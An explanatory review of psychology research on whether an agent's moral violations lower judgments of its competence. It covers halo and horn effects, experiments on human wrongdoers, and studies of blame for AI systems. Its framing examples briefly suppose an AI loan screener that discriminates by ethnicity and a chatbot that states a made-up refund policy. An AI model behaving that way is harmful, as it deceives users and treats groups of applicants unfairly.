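# How Moral Violations by an AI System Change Judgments of Its Competence

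## Morality, competence and the halo effect

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system lies to a user, cheats on a task or treats one group of people worse than another, observers may conclude both that it has behaved badly and that it is bad at its job. Psychologists have known for about a century that an opinion of one quality in a person tends to affect opinions of that person's other qualities. Whether bad conduct in particular changes people's estimate of skill is a newer question, and researchers have only recently begun to ask it about machines. Such a change could affect which systems people keep using, since they choose partly by how capable they think a system is.

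A hypothetical bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications. In a test on old loans with known outcomes, the system correctly predicts repayment or default 90 per cent of the time. A reporter then finds that it turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same income and debts. This finding doesn't change the test result, which already counted any mistakes the system makes about that group. But a newspaper reader who knows both facts may well estimate the system's accuracy at below 90 per cent. There could be a decent reason for the lower estimate, since a bank that never checked for bias may also have run a sloppy test. Or the reader may simply dislike the system and rate it lower on everything.

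The discrimination in this example is a moral violation, meaning an act that observers judge to break a moral norm. This definition applies whether or not software can deserve blame.

### Two dimensions of judgment

Most research on how people form impressions of one another starts from two dimensions, which Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, call warmth and competence. They link warmth to an animal's need to judge whether a stranger means harm, and competence to its need to judge whether the stranger can do harm. In work from one laboratory that they review, the two dimensions accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in how people saw everyday social behaviour. Competence is the ability to do a task or reach a goal, including skill, knowledge and intelligence. Perceived competence is how competent people think an agent is, which can differ from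 how well the agent performs.

Fiske and colleagues include friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality under warmth. Goodwin (2015) objects that this combines warmth with moral character, when people often have one without the other. Goodwin's examples are the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was highly principled but severe with his students, and L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, who had great charm but a doubtful moral character. Ordinary raters also make this distinction. When they scored traits from 1 to 9 for how much each helps in judging someone's moral character, traits such as honesty, fairness and loyalty averaged 7.64, and traits such as sociability and playfulness averaged 5.15. For judging warmth, the averages were 5.50 and 7.32, respectively. In ratings of people whom the participants knew well, moral traits explained almost eight times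 as much of the variation in general impressions as pure warmth traits did.

Warmth and morality are easy to confuse in chatbots, because companies design them to sound friendly. A chatbot that cheerfully states a made-up refund policy is warm but untruthful. If an experimenter makes a chatbot curt and people then rate it as less competent, the experimenter has learned something about the effect of warmth but little about the effect of morality.

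People also weigh good and bad evidence differently when judging morality than when judging competence. According to Fiske and colleagues, one mean or dishonest act can destroy a person's reputation for decency, because observers attribute it to character. A competent person, such as the absent-minded professor, can make a few silly mistakes and still be seen as competent. People may be less forgiving of mistakes by machines. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) report in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in an AI system falls quickly once people see it make errors, especially on tasks that look easy.

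### The halo effect and the horn effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in a 1920 article on the ratings that army officers gave their men. His evidence was a set of correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores move together on a scale from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning not at all. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, repeats some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at +.58 with leadership, +.64 with character and +.51 with physique. Eight judges rated the same men on general ability as an officer and on flying, a highly specialised skill, and the average correlation was +.67. Thorndike thought such figures too high and too even for qualities that have so little to do with each other. He concluded that the officers had formed a general opinion of each man and let it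 influence all their other judgments of him.

"Halo" usually refers to the favourable case, in which a good impression of one quality raises ratings of others. In the unfavourable case, a bad impression of one quality lowers ratings of others. Later writers called this the horn effect, after the devil's horns. The textbook already describes both cases. In the unfavourable one, a judge who dislikes a man rates him low on every desirable ability. A reader who rates the loan system as less accurate because they dislike its bias would be showing a horn effect.

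Thorndike's numbers are suggestive, but they cannot prove that one rating influenced another. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) give two other possible explanations in *The Halo Effect*. The two qualities may really go together, in which case the raters are right. Raters may also have different standards, which can produce a correlation without any influence. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a football player who admires brawn and a hearty manner, and a drama student who prefers lean looks and verbal wit. If brawny men tend to be hearty and lean men witty, each student will rate the same people highly for both looks and likability, though the two students will pick different people.

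Surveys alone cannot show whether an AI system's misconduct changes ratings of its competence. If respondents who think a chatbot is honest also tend to think it is accurate, the chatbot may be both, or technology enthusiasts may rate it highly on everything. Judgments of accuracy may also influence judgments of honesty. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) found across nine studies with 3,895 participants that people infer moral qualities in an AI system from its intelligence. To test the effect of misconduct, a researcher has to vary it, randomly assign who hears about it, and hold everything else constant.

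Nisbett and Wilson ran an experiment of this kind on likability. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. In one he was enthusiastic and respectful of his students. In the other he was cold and distrustful, and said he set weekly quizzes because students would not otherwise do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one version. Those who saw the friendly version liked him much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an 8-point scale). Most of them also found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students were evenly split on his accent in the friendly version but overwhelmingly disliked it in the cold one. The instructor might have smiled more when he played the friendly part, so the researchers showed the films without sound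 to 34 other students, whose ratings barely differed between the two versions.

The students did not notice the influence. Most of those asked said that their liking for the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version tended to reverse cause and effect, believing that his accent and looks had made them dislike him. People asked directly whether a system's misconduct changed their view of its skill may therefore also answer inaccurately.

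Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use a general impression to guess at qualities they know little about. In the strong form, the impression changes their judgment of something they can observe directly, such as a face on a screen. An experimenter could test for either form with the loan system. People who never see the accuracy figure have to guess how competent the system is, so it would be unsurprising if they gave it somewhat lower competence ratings after learning that it discriminates. Lower ratings from people who can see the 90 per cent figure would be harder to explain as guesswork.

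The 1977 experiment is a limited guide to that case. It had no neutral interview, so we cannot tell how much the friendly manner raised the ratings and how much the cold manner lowered them. Finding an accent pleasant is also very different from thinking somebody is good at a job.

### Three predictions about wrongdoing and competence

*Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2018) describes three ways that news of a moral violation might affect perceived competence. The competing hypotheses take their names from the paper's experiments on human wrongdoers.

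The inept sinner hypothesis holds that wrongdoing makes a person seem less competent. Stellar and Willer reason that people who harm others seem not to understand other people or their norms, and that most kinds of success depend on dealing with other people. This argument fits a chatbot better than a loan-screening system, which nobody expects to have social skills.

Under the evil genius hypothesis, wrongdoing raises perceived competence, because an agent that ignores the harm it does can pursue its goal more single-mindedly. A reader might decide that the bank's system discriminates because it has found a profitable pattern and follows it regardless of the harm. Much of the evidence for this idea concerns warmth, and some of it concerns groups. People see the rich, for instance, as competent but cold. Fiske and colleagues report that ratings of warmth and competence often correlate positively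 when people judge individuals and negatively when they judge social groups. Judgments of AI could follow either pattern, since people may have in mind one particular chatbot or AI as a whole.

Moral decoupling means that people judge competence separately from morality, so wrongdoing does not change their competence ratings. Theorists who treat the two dimensions as independent would expect this.

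One experiment can test all three ideas. Two groups read the same description of the loan system, including the 90 per cent figure, but only one group also reads about the discrimination. If that group rates the system as less competent than the other group does, the result supports the inept sinner hypothesis. If it rates the system as more competent, the result supports the evil genius hypothesis. Equal ratings support moral decoupling, provided the study is large enough to detect a difference. If the comparison group instead reads about an exceptionally fair system, any gap could come from credit for the good system rather than a penalty for the bad one.

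A drop in competence ratings could have more than one cause. A pure horn effect should lower ratings of every favourable trait by roughly the same amount, including those unrelated to lending, such as the look of the system's interface. Stellar and Willer expect competence ratings to fall further than ratings of other traits, and to fall because of some identifiable belief about the wrongdoer. Researchers who ask only about competence cannot tell these explanations apart.

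### Trust, performance and use

Many studies of AI measure trust instead of competence. Trust divides similarly into performance trust, which is trust that a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which is trust that it is honest, fair and well-meaning. Everett and colleagues note that people can have moral trust in a system that has no real benevolence or honesty, as long as they treat it as a moral agent.

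One common questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, has 16 items, listed in full in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). Half of them measure performance trust, such as "skilled", "competent" and "predictable", and the other half measure moral trust, such as "sincere" and "principled". The two halves overlap a little, because the performance items include "someone you can count on", which many people would use to describe a friend's character.

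Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), tested whether people distinguish trust in a robot's performance from trust in its morality. Their 759 participants read about a robot, rated it on 16 items, then read that its behaviour had changed and rated it again. In one version, an airport security robot that selects suspicious travellers for pat-downs began to disregard the airport's procedures. The changes in ratings formed separate clusters for performance and moral items, which supports the distinction. But the two clusters showed notably similar patterns, and evidence about one quality also affected ratings of the other. This suggests that judgments of conduct and competence influence each other. The airport example is weak evidence of that, though, because a security robot that ignores procedures is doing its job badly as well as acting wrongly.

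Perceived competence also differs from measured performance and from willingness to use a system. The loan system's measured performance is 90 per cent, but one customer may believe that figure and refuse to deal with the bank on principle, while another may think the system hopeless and apply anyway because no other bank will lend. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people said they trusted an AI system and then did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgments to a similar degree on the advice of either. A fall in use after a scandal therefore does not show that anyone thinks the product works less well. Researchers also need to know how the system performs, as well as what people think of it, to assess trust calibration, which is the match between how far people trust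 a system and how far it deserves trust on the task at hand.

### Effect sizes, interactions and mediation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who read about the loan system's discrimination rate its competence at 4.5 out of 7 on average, while people who do not read about it give 5.0. Half a point could be a lot or a little, depending on how much individual ratings vary. Cohen's d takes this into account by dividing the gap between the averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average:

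d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 1 point, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the comparison group would score the system above the discrimination group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Stellar and Willer aimed for 50 to 60 people in each group, which they calculated was enough to detect an effect of 0.5. Groups of that size would miss a true effect of 0.2 about four times in five, so a finding of "no difference" can be weak evidence for moral decoupling.

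An interaction means that the size of one effect depends on another factor. If discrimination lowers a human loan officer's perceived competence by 1.0 point and an AI system's by 0.5, the interaction is the half-point difference between the two drops. Researchers have to test that difference directly. A common mistake is to conclude that people judge the two differently because the drop is statistically significant for the human but not for the AI, when the drops may be almost the same size.

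Mediation analysis tries to establish how an effect comes about. Perhaps news of the discrimination makes people think that the system understands applicants poorly, and this belief lowers their rating of its competence. Suppose the news lowers perceived understanding by 0.8 points and, among people who read the same description, each point of perceived understanding is associated with 0.4 points of perceived competence. Then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 points of the half-point drop come from that belief, and the other 0.18 do not. The 0.4 is the weak point because it comes from a correlation between two ratings by the same people, the kind of evidence Thorndike had, and a general dislike of the system could lower both ratings. An experimenter can test the explanation better by changing the belief directly, for instance by telling some readers that the system understands applicants very well and checking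 whether the drop disappears.

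## Experiments on people who do wrong

Most people say they can't judge how well a man does his job from his private misconduct. Stellar and Willer began with a pilot study of this belief. They told 98 American adults about a doctor who had cheated on his spouse, an engineer who had neglected an elderly parent and a waiter who had shoplifted a pair of sneakers, and asked whether this information helped them judge each man's likely competence at work. Eighty-two per cent said no for all three men. More people saw a connection in the waiter's case than in the other two, but 83 per cent still said his theft was irrelevant.

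In the first experiment, learning about a man's private morals changed how well people expected him to do his job, although people say they keep the two judgments separate, as moral decoupling describes. Ninety-eight students read about a biotechnology researcher, an investment banker and a teacher, all moderately good at their jobs, and predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 how well each would do in future. After twenty minutes of unrelated questionnaires, they learned one fact about each man's private life and rated him again. A bad fact, such as stealing from a shop, lowered the rating by 1.17 points on average. A good fact on the same subject, such as returning an expensive item that had fallen into his bag by accident, raised it by 0.37.

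Someone who rates the same man twice, with one new fact in between, can guess what the researchers are after. Stellar and Willer therefore ran a larger experiment in which 490 students rated each man only once. Some read about moral or immoral acts outside work. Others read that the man had quickly picked up a hobby such as swimming or painting, or had failed to learn it. The average ratings of how good he was at his job, again from 0 to 10, were:

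| Type of news | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Moral (theft, neglect or infidelity, or their opposites) | 7.40 | 4.57 |
| Non-moral (learning a hobby) | 6.63 | 6.29 |

Comparisons with the non-moral groups separate the penalty for bad conduct from the credit for good conduct. Immoral men scored 1.72 points below men who had failed at a hobby, while moral men scored only 0.77 above men who had succeeded at one. Most of the gap between immoral and moral men (4.57 versus 7.40) is therefore a penalty. Its size is harder to interpret, because neglecting a parent is far worse news than failing to learn to swim. Stellar and Willer acknowledge that they did not match the two kinds of news for intensity. An equally unpleasant non-moral fact might have lowered the men's scores more than failing to learn to swim did.

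### Dislike or doubt about skill

A horn effect could explain all of these results. People dislike thieves and cheats, and that dislike could lower their ratings of competence even if they don't believe morals and skill are linked. Stellar and Willer tried in several ways to separate the effect of dislike from the effect of such a belief.

One laboratory experiment measured how much participants disliked a wrongdoer, in order to adjust for it when comparing ratings of his competence. The participants were 150 students, nearly all of them women, who read notes about a man who had supposedly taken part in an earlier study. In one version, two observers reported that he had cheated to win prize money. In another, they reported that the experimenter had accidentally given him the answers and that he had admitted it without looking at them. In the third, the observers left the comments section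 blank. Students who read about the cheating rated his competence as a student and employee at 4.13 out of 7, compared with 5.14 when the comments were blank. Those who read about his honesty rated it at 5.18, almost the same as with blank comments.

The penalty shrank but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for how much students liked him. For ratings of general competence, the different notes explained 12 per cent of the variation before the adjustment and 5 per cent after it, so dislike may account for more than half of that effect. The true share could be larger, because a single question about liking is a rough measure, and adjusting for a rough measure usually removes too little. Stellar and Willer also raise a simpler explanation, that a man who cheats on a task may do so because he is bad at it.

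Another experiment measured many traits at once, since a pure horn effect should lower ratings of them all about equally. The researchers told 190 adults either that a man had done something cruel or dishonest, such as taking money from a collection jar for homeless children, or that he had done something kind on the same theme. Participants then compared him with the average person on 41 positive traits. Separate groups had already rated how social and how moral each trait was, and the researchers kept only those with little moral content.

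The gap between ratings of the good man and the bad man grew by 0.13 points for each extra point of a trait's sociality on a 5-point scale, which counts against a pure horn effect. But sociality explains little of the drop in competence. Raters had given "competent" and "capable" an average sociality score of about 3.1, and "frugal", the least social trait, 1.95. That difference predicts a gap only about 0.15 points wider for competence than for frugality. The good man scored 5.34 for competence and the bad man 3.13, a gap of 2.21 points. A trait's moral flavour mattered more than its sociality, adding 0.49 points to the gap for each point on a 7-point scale, even though the traits were chosen for having little of it. The experiment had no neutral man, so some of the 2.21 points may be credit the good man got for kindness.

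In a further experiment comparing morality with warmth, 193 adults saw a man's average ratings from ten coworkers. Some saw a morality rating of either 7.87 or 2.13 out of 10, and others saw one of the same two numbers for warmth, meaning how sociable, happy and playful he was. Participants rated the immoral man's competence at 5.28 and the moral man's at 6.27, a d of roughly 0.55. They rated the cold man at 6.00 and the warm man at 5.77, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The horn effect doesn't easily explain this result, because general likability should have helped the warm man too. The result also doesn't clearly support Stellar and Willer's prediction that coldness would make a man seem more competent.

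### Does wrongdoing signal poor social skills?

Stellar and Willer's explanation is that observers take a moral violation as a sign of low social intelligence. Social intelligence is the ability to understand what others feel, adapt to circumstances, follow social norms and manage the impression one makes. Someone who spreads a vicious rumour could seem to lack all of these skills, since they have hurt a colleague, broken a norm and risked their own reputation. That would count against them in any job that involves other people.

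The laboratory experiment gave this idea some early support. Judgments of the cheating student's competence fell more for working in teams, leading a group and asking instructors for help than for driving, studying and handing in papers on time.

The researchers then tested it by showing 195 participants a video of two men playing a trust game, a standard exercise in experimental economics. Player 1 received 10 dollars and sent all of it to Player 2, and the experimenter quadrupled it. Player 2 then either split the 40 dollars or kept everything. Viewers rated the selfish Player 2 at 5.23 out of 10 for competence and the fair one at 8.16. In a mediation analysis, perceived social intelligence accounted for the whole difference, and perceived self-control added nothing once social intelligence was in the model.

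This evidence is weaker than it looks because the items that measured social intelligence included "intelligent" and "sophisticated and educated", which are close to measures of competence. A mediator that overlaps with the outcome will appear to explain it whatever the true cause. After the researchers adjusted for perceived social intelligence, the selfish player's competence rating was 0.70 points *higher* than the fair player's. The evil genius hypothesis would predict this for a selfish man with good social skills, but adjusting for an overlapping measure can also overcorrect and reverse a real effect.

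The same participants guessed how Player 2 had ranked among 100 people in a contest to build a tall tower. Half read that he had worked alone, and half that he had worked with three new people. Poor social skills should hurt a man more in a group, so if the social intelligence explanation were right, his selfishness should have made a bigger difference to his expected rank there, but it did not. This is evidence against the explanation whether 1 was the best rank or the worst. The paper says 1 was the best, but it reports an average rank of 38 for the selfish player and 74 for the fair one, which would mean that people expected the selfish player to do better. Stellar and Willer do not explain the mismatch, so we can't tell from the ranks which player people expected to do better.

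The coworker experiment used a cleaner measure, in which participants guessed what percentage of questions the man had answered correctly on four tests of social intelligence and three of general intelligence, including an IQ test. Guesses about social intelligence accounted for roughly 0.4 of the 1-point difference in judged competence. This result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers controlled for guesses about general intelligence. Stellar and Willer suggest that this adjustment may have removed something essential, since both kinds of test measure a form of intelligence. If so, the data cannot show that social intelligence in particular matters.

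The final experiment was the most direct test because it changed what people believed about the man's social intelligence. In it, 205 adults again saw coworkers' ratings of a moral or an immoral man, and half also saw that he had scored 8.01 out of 10 for social intelligence. Without that score, people rated the immoral man's competence at 5.56 and the moral man's at 6.44. With it, they rated the immoral man at 6.28 and the moral man at 6.58. Only the first gap is statistically significant, and Stellar and Willer conclude that high social intelligence eliminated the effect.

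That conclusion is too strong. The gap shrank from 0.88 points to 0.30, but the interaction was not statistically significant (p = .25). If the gap had not really changed, chance alone would still produce a difference of at least 0.58 points about one time in four. The experiment was also too small, with around 50 people in each group, and would have detected a true difference of 0.58 only about one time in five. The results fit the social intelligence explanation, but they fit an unchanged penalty nearly as well.

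### Wrongdoers with a record of success

The men in these experiments were of average or unknown ability, so participants had little besides the misconduct to judge them by. In *Disgraced Professionals*, Lee, Priniski and colleagues (2021) tested the same idea with men who had impressive careers. Each of the 202 American participants read about two such men, either entertainers or researchers. One had an innocent hobby, and the other had committed several sexual assaults or a drug-related murder. A typical profile described a biologist who had won a college research award for work on the coelacanth, an ancient kind of fish, and had then shot his neighbour in a quarrel over drugs and money.

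Participants rated the criminals' competence at 5.43 out of 7 and the innocent men's at 5.70. This drop is real but small for murder and sexual assault, at less than 5 per cent of the length of the scale. In Stellar and Willer's experiment with 490 students, competence ratings dropped by 17 per cent of the scale from the hobby group to the immoral group, where the wrongs were theft, neglect and infidelity. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in many other ways, but it fits the idea that people rely on moral information mainly when they know little about someone's skill.

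Participants also rated the criminals' past work lower, giving their main accomplishments 4.96, compared with 5.38 for the innocent men's. This is hard to explain as a guess about ability. A shooting cannot change how far an earlier paper advanced the study of fish, unless participants suspected that a murderer might also have faked his data. The result looks more like the strong form of the halo effect, since participants had a description of the work in front of them. The largest difference was in ratings of how much the men had contributed to society and their field, which were 5.56 for the innocent men and 4.83 for the criminals, but a murder could reasonably lower that rating.

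Lee and colleagues also tested why competence ratings fell. When they analyzed perceived social intelligence by itself, it seemed to explain the drop, as Stellar and Willer had found. They then added a measure of psychological involvement, meaning how much participants could relate to the man, found him interesting and expected to feel comfortable with him. With both measures in the analysis, involvement explained the drop and social intelligence no longer did. Lee and colleagues think that people distance themselves from an immoral person to protect their own self-image, and rate his talents lower in the process. A simpler explanation is that participants stopped liking him, which would again be the horn effect. This analysis has the usual weakness of mediation, but it shows how easily social intelligence can lose its apparent role when researchers measure a competing explanation.

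### Experts who work for money

Clients usually learn something about the quality of an expert's work, such as whether a repaired car starts. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, Stasiuk, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2023) gave 413 Polish participants this kind of information about one expert, who was a financial adviser, a car mechanic or a physician. The expert either solved the client's problem or made a mistake, and acted either to help the client or mainly for money. For example, the mechanic who acted for money overcharged a customer who needed his car for a holiday. Participants then rated the expert's competence (skills, knowledge and effectiveness), the expert's morality and their overall impression of the expert on scales from −5 to +5.

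Participants rated profit-seeking experts as less competent, even though they knew whether the problem had been solved. Across the three experiments, the standardised effect of a good motive on rated competence was .25, on a scale similar to that of a correlation, where 0 means no effect. The effect was not statistically significant for the mechanic alone. Solving the problem had an effect of .77, about three times as large.

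Competence also affected moral judgments, as participants rated experts who made a mistake as less moral than experts who succeeded, with a standardised effect of .35. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the text told participants that every expert had first examined the case thoroughly. Social intelligence also cannot easily explain why a botched repair makes a mechanic look dishonest. Stasiuk and colleagues suggest that people form an overall good or bad opinion of the expert, which influences both ratings. They also suggest that competence in paid work is partly a moral matter, because a professional owes the client a good job, and that serving the client's interests is part of being good at the job. On that view, the two ratings should overlap to some extent.

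The researchers noticed this overlap only afterwards, in ratings of competence and morality that they had included just to check that their stories worked. Their main question was whether competence or morality matters more to the overall impression. Participants thought well of experts who succeeded, even if they were greedy, and badly of experts who failed, even if they were kind.

### Harm for a good reason

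Doing harm can also make a person look more competent. Rom (2017), in *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, studied how people see those who would hurt someone to save a larger number. In the first experiment, 100 American adults learned how a student called Brad had answered three moral dilemmas. In one, smothering a crying baby would stop soldiers from killing a group of townspeople. In another, a vaccine would kill some patients but save many more. Brad either consistently approved of the harm or consistently rejected it.

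When Brad accepted harm, participants rated him as less warm (4.50 out of 7 against 5.45) and less moral (4.70 against 5.80) than when he refused, but more competent (5.49 against 4.86). A later experiment suggested a reason for this. Participants thought Brad had relied more on logic when he accepted harm, and this belief statistically accounted for his higher competence rating. When he refused, he seemed to have followed his feelings, which made him look warmer.

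This resembles the evil genius hypothesis, but participants may not have seen Brad as evil. His morality score of 4.70 is above the midpoint of the scale, so many probably saw a decent person making a terrible choice. Rom tested this by lowering the stakes for some of another 200 participants. In the new versions, the deadly vaccine cured only the common cold, and killing the baby spared the townspeople from forced labour. Brad's morality score for accepting harm dropped to 3.45, and accepting it no longer made him seem more competent. His competence score was 4.72 if he accepted the harm and 4.97 if he rejected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When he accepted harm to save lives, he scored much higher, at 5.44. People seem to give credit for the reasoning behind a harmful choice only when that reasoning is good.

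The competence measure is also somewhat questionable because it included "confident", "independent" and "competitive" alongside "competent" and "intelligent". A man willing to kill one person to save several may seem tougher and more sure of himself without seeming any better at a job. Participants always saw Brad either accept or refuse the harm, so the experiments cannot show whether accepting it raised his rating or refusing it lowered it.

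### Keeping skill and morality apart

Supporters of a disgraced politician or athlete often argue that the scandal has nothing to do with the work. In *Tip of the Hat, Wag of the Finger*, Bhattacharjee, Berman and Reed (2013) named this separation moral decoupling and distinguished it from moral rationalisation, in which people excuse the act itself. A fan who decouples can call a hockey player a superb athlete and still say that beating his wife was vile, without having to claim, as a fan who rationalises does, that the beating was not so bad.

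To see whether decoupling changes ratings, the researchers had 121 people in Philadelphia read three short statements and write about a situation where the statements might apply. One group read arguments that a person's private actions should not affect judgments of their job performance, a second read excuses for immoral behaviour, such as the pressure of circumstances, and a third read about the importance of humour. In what seemed to be a separate study, everyone then read about the visionary head of an electronics company who had supported racist and sexist hiring policies.

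Participants who had read the arguments for decoupling rated his performance at 5.82 out of 7, while those who had read about humour rated it at 4.64. The two groups condemned the hiring policies about equally. The group that had read excuses condemned them a little less, but did not rate his performance significantly higher than the humour group did. Decoupling and rationalisation therefore work differently, although both made people more willing to keep buying the company's products.

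The experiment shows that people can keep the two judgments apart when prompted, but it is poor evidence that they do so unprompted. In the other two groups, participants who thought worse of the man's conduct also tended to think worse of his performance, with a correlation of −.27. Only those who had read the arguments for decoupling showed no such link. Most people in Stellar and Willer's pilot study already agreed that private misconduct is irrelevant to work, so the arguments may have reminded participants to apply a rule they believed in. Participants may also have guessed from the arguments what answer the researchers wanted, though none reported suspecting that the two tasks were related. Nobody rated the executive without hearing about the scandal, so we can't tell whether 5.82 is as high as his rating would have been without it.

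Decoupling, or judging performance separately from morality, is harder when the wrongdoing bears on the job. In another experiment, 89 people read about a successful baseball player or a successful state governor who admitted either to taking steroids or to evading taxes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these pairs because each act matters much more in one job than in the other. Support for the baseball player was lower after steroids (3.19 out of 7) than after tax evasion (4.62), while support for the governor was lower after tax evasion (3.48) than after steroids (4.85). The severity of the acts cannot explain this pattern, because each act was more damaging for a different man. When the act was relevant to the job, participants also found it harder to separate performance from morality, and they rated the man's performance lower. The lower rating is partly reasonable for the baseball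 player, because steroids may have helped him hit home runs.

Wrongdoing can lower perceived competence even when it is unrelated to the person's work, though relevance affects the size of the penalty. The thefts and infidelities in Stellar and Willer's experiments took place outside work, as did the murder that reduced the biologist's reputation for talent.

### Choosing the skilled rogue

People may still hire someone whose morals they disapprove of. In *Doing well versus doing good*, Kirmani, Hamilton and colleagues (2017) studied how customers choose between a skilled provider with poor morals and an honest one with less skill. Three of the four researchers describe one of the experiments in a summary for estate agents, *Doing Well vs. Doing Good* by Kirmani, Hamilton and Thompson. Participants answered trivia questions for 50 cents each and, for help when they got stuck, chose either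 an adviser with an 86 per cent success rate who had behaved immorally or a morally upstanding one with a 55 per cent success rate. Sixty-four per cent chose the more skilled adviser.

In a similar study, most of the 382 participants preferred the more skilled but less moral personal trainer, according to *Do Consumers Care More About Businesses' Competence or Morality?*, a MarketingProfs news item about the research.

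These choices do not show that people judge competence separately from morality. The quiz players knew both advisers' success rates, so they did not need to guess who was better. On those figures, the immoral adviser's help was worth an average of 43 cents a question and the honest adviser's about 28, yet 36 per cent of players passed up the extra money. Some may have doubted that a dishonest man would be right 86 per cent of the time. Others may have believed the figure and still refused to deal with him. To tell these two groups apart, the researchers would have had to ask players how many questions they expected each adviser to get right.

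The preference for skill also had limits. Kirmani and colleagues had predicted it only for cases in which the dishonesty does not directly harm the customer, as when an estate agent cheats on an expense account rather than lying to buyers about the state of a roof. Sympathy could reverse the choice as well. When the researchers added that the honest adviser came from a poor family and had a true passion for learning, 73 per cent of players picked him, although his success rate was still 55 per cent. A similar story about the immoral adviser did not make players more likely to pick him.

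## Experiments that describe an AI or a human as good or bad

People can think less of an AI system for wrongdoing only if they believe it has done something wrong. When a smart speaker interrupts its owner, one person will find it rude and another will think it is faulty. The second person has learned about the product's quality but has not seen a moral violation.

Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, tested whether people judge the same act differently when a machine does it. They chose cases using moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments rest on basic concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one case, a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans. In another, a robot referee makes bad calls that help its favoured team. Matching cases had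 a human worker and a human referee. In the second of two studies, 281 people each rated six cases, one for each concern, in which the wrongdoers were either all human or all artificial.

Participants rated the wrongness of acts by humans at 3.56 on a 5-point scale and acts by machines at 3.41. They called an act "not morally wrong" 17.7 per cent of the time when a human did it and 21.9 per cent when a machine did. Both gaps are small, but they vary a lot with the type of act. In cases of disobedience, such as a robot turning its back while its user questions its work, 39 per cent saw nothing wrong, compared with 18 per cent when an employee did the same to a boss. For unfairness, the wrongness ratings were nearly equal for humans and machines. The biased loan-screening system falls under unfairness, so most people would probably see its conduct as wrong.

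He, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological and Brain Responses to Artificial Intelligence's Violation of Community Ethics*, found a similarly small difference among 40 Chinese students. The students rated betrayals at 1.50 when a human committed them and 1.64 when an AI did, on a scale from 1 (totally immoral) to 5 (totally moral). They also rated disobedience as less immoral when it came from an AI. An early electrical brain response, which the researchers interpret as a first moral intuition, was also weaker for the AI's acts. Still, given the 1.64 rating, the students almost certainly thought the AI's betrayals were wrong.

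### Why blame for AI goes up in one study and down in another

Maninger and Shank found a much larger difference between humans and machines in blame than in wrongness. Participants rated blame at 3.88 for the humans and 2.34 for the machines on a 5-point scale. They also thought the machines had less ability to change the outcome (2.01 against 3.60 on a 4-point scale), and judged 44 per cent of the machines' acts intentional, compared with 82 per cent of the humans'.

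These excuses could reflect a low opinion of an AI system's competence, since people make them when they think it could not have done otherwise. In the same study, people who thought a wrongdoer was more able to change the outcome blamed it more, so an AI could receive little blame because people think it is not capable of much. A low blame rating therefore does not show that people still consider the AI competent.

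*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) appears to contradict the finding on blame. The researchers gave 195 undergraduates the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Either a railway worker or an AI program diverted the trolley or left it alone. On a 100-point scale, students rated the AI's behaviour as less moral than the worker's (53.13 against 61.68, a d of about 0.3) and blamed the AI more (43.97 against 31.63).

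The AI got the lower rating whether it chose to kill one person or let five die. The choice hardly affected the ratings, which suggests that students were not objecting to either option in particular. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people dislike an AI making this kind of decision at all. Students did not rate the AI's behaviour as significantly more wrong or less permissible, and 53.13 is near the middle of the scale, so few of them can have seen the behaviour as a serious violation.

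The difference also did not appear in every experiment. In a second experiment, 194 students judged the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save the five people is to push somebody in front of the trolley. Pushing the person lowered the morality rating from 63.77 to 37.52, whether a human or an AI did it. When another 236 students judged both dilemmas, the AI's morality ratings were not reliably lower than the human's in either, although students still found the AI's behaviour in the trolley case less permissible.

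The findings on blame probably conflict partly because the humans in the two studies were not equally blameworthy. Most of Maninger and Shank's human wrongdoers insulted, cheated or betrayed somebody on purpose and without good reason, while a machine that did the same could be excused because it lacked intentions. The railway worker faced a terrible choice that he had not created, and students blamed him very little. People may sympathize less with an AI program in that position, especially if they think it should not be there. Neither study tested this explanation, and the participants also differed, since Maninger and Shank recruited theirs through an online work platform.

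Studies of plain violations, such as an AI lying or discriminating, are a better guide to judgments of competence than studies of dilemmas in which observers must weigh one death against five. Observers will mostly agree that a plain violation was wrong, though they will disagree about whether the AI or somebody else should be held responsible.

### Blame and the human-like mind

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for wrongs done by AI systems. The cases came from real incidents, such as photo software that labelled a man's African American friends as gorillas. On average, participants assigned 40 per cent of the responsibility to the programmer, 35 per cent to the company, 17 per cent to the government and only 8 per cent to the AI itself.

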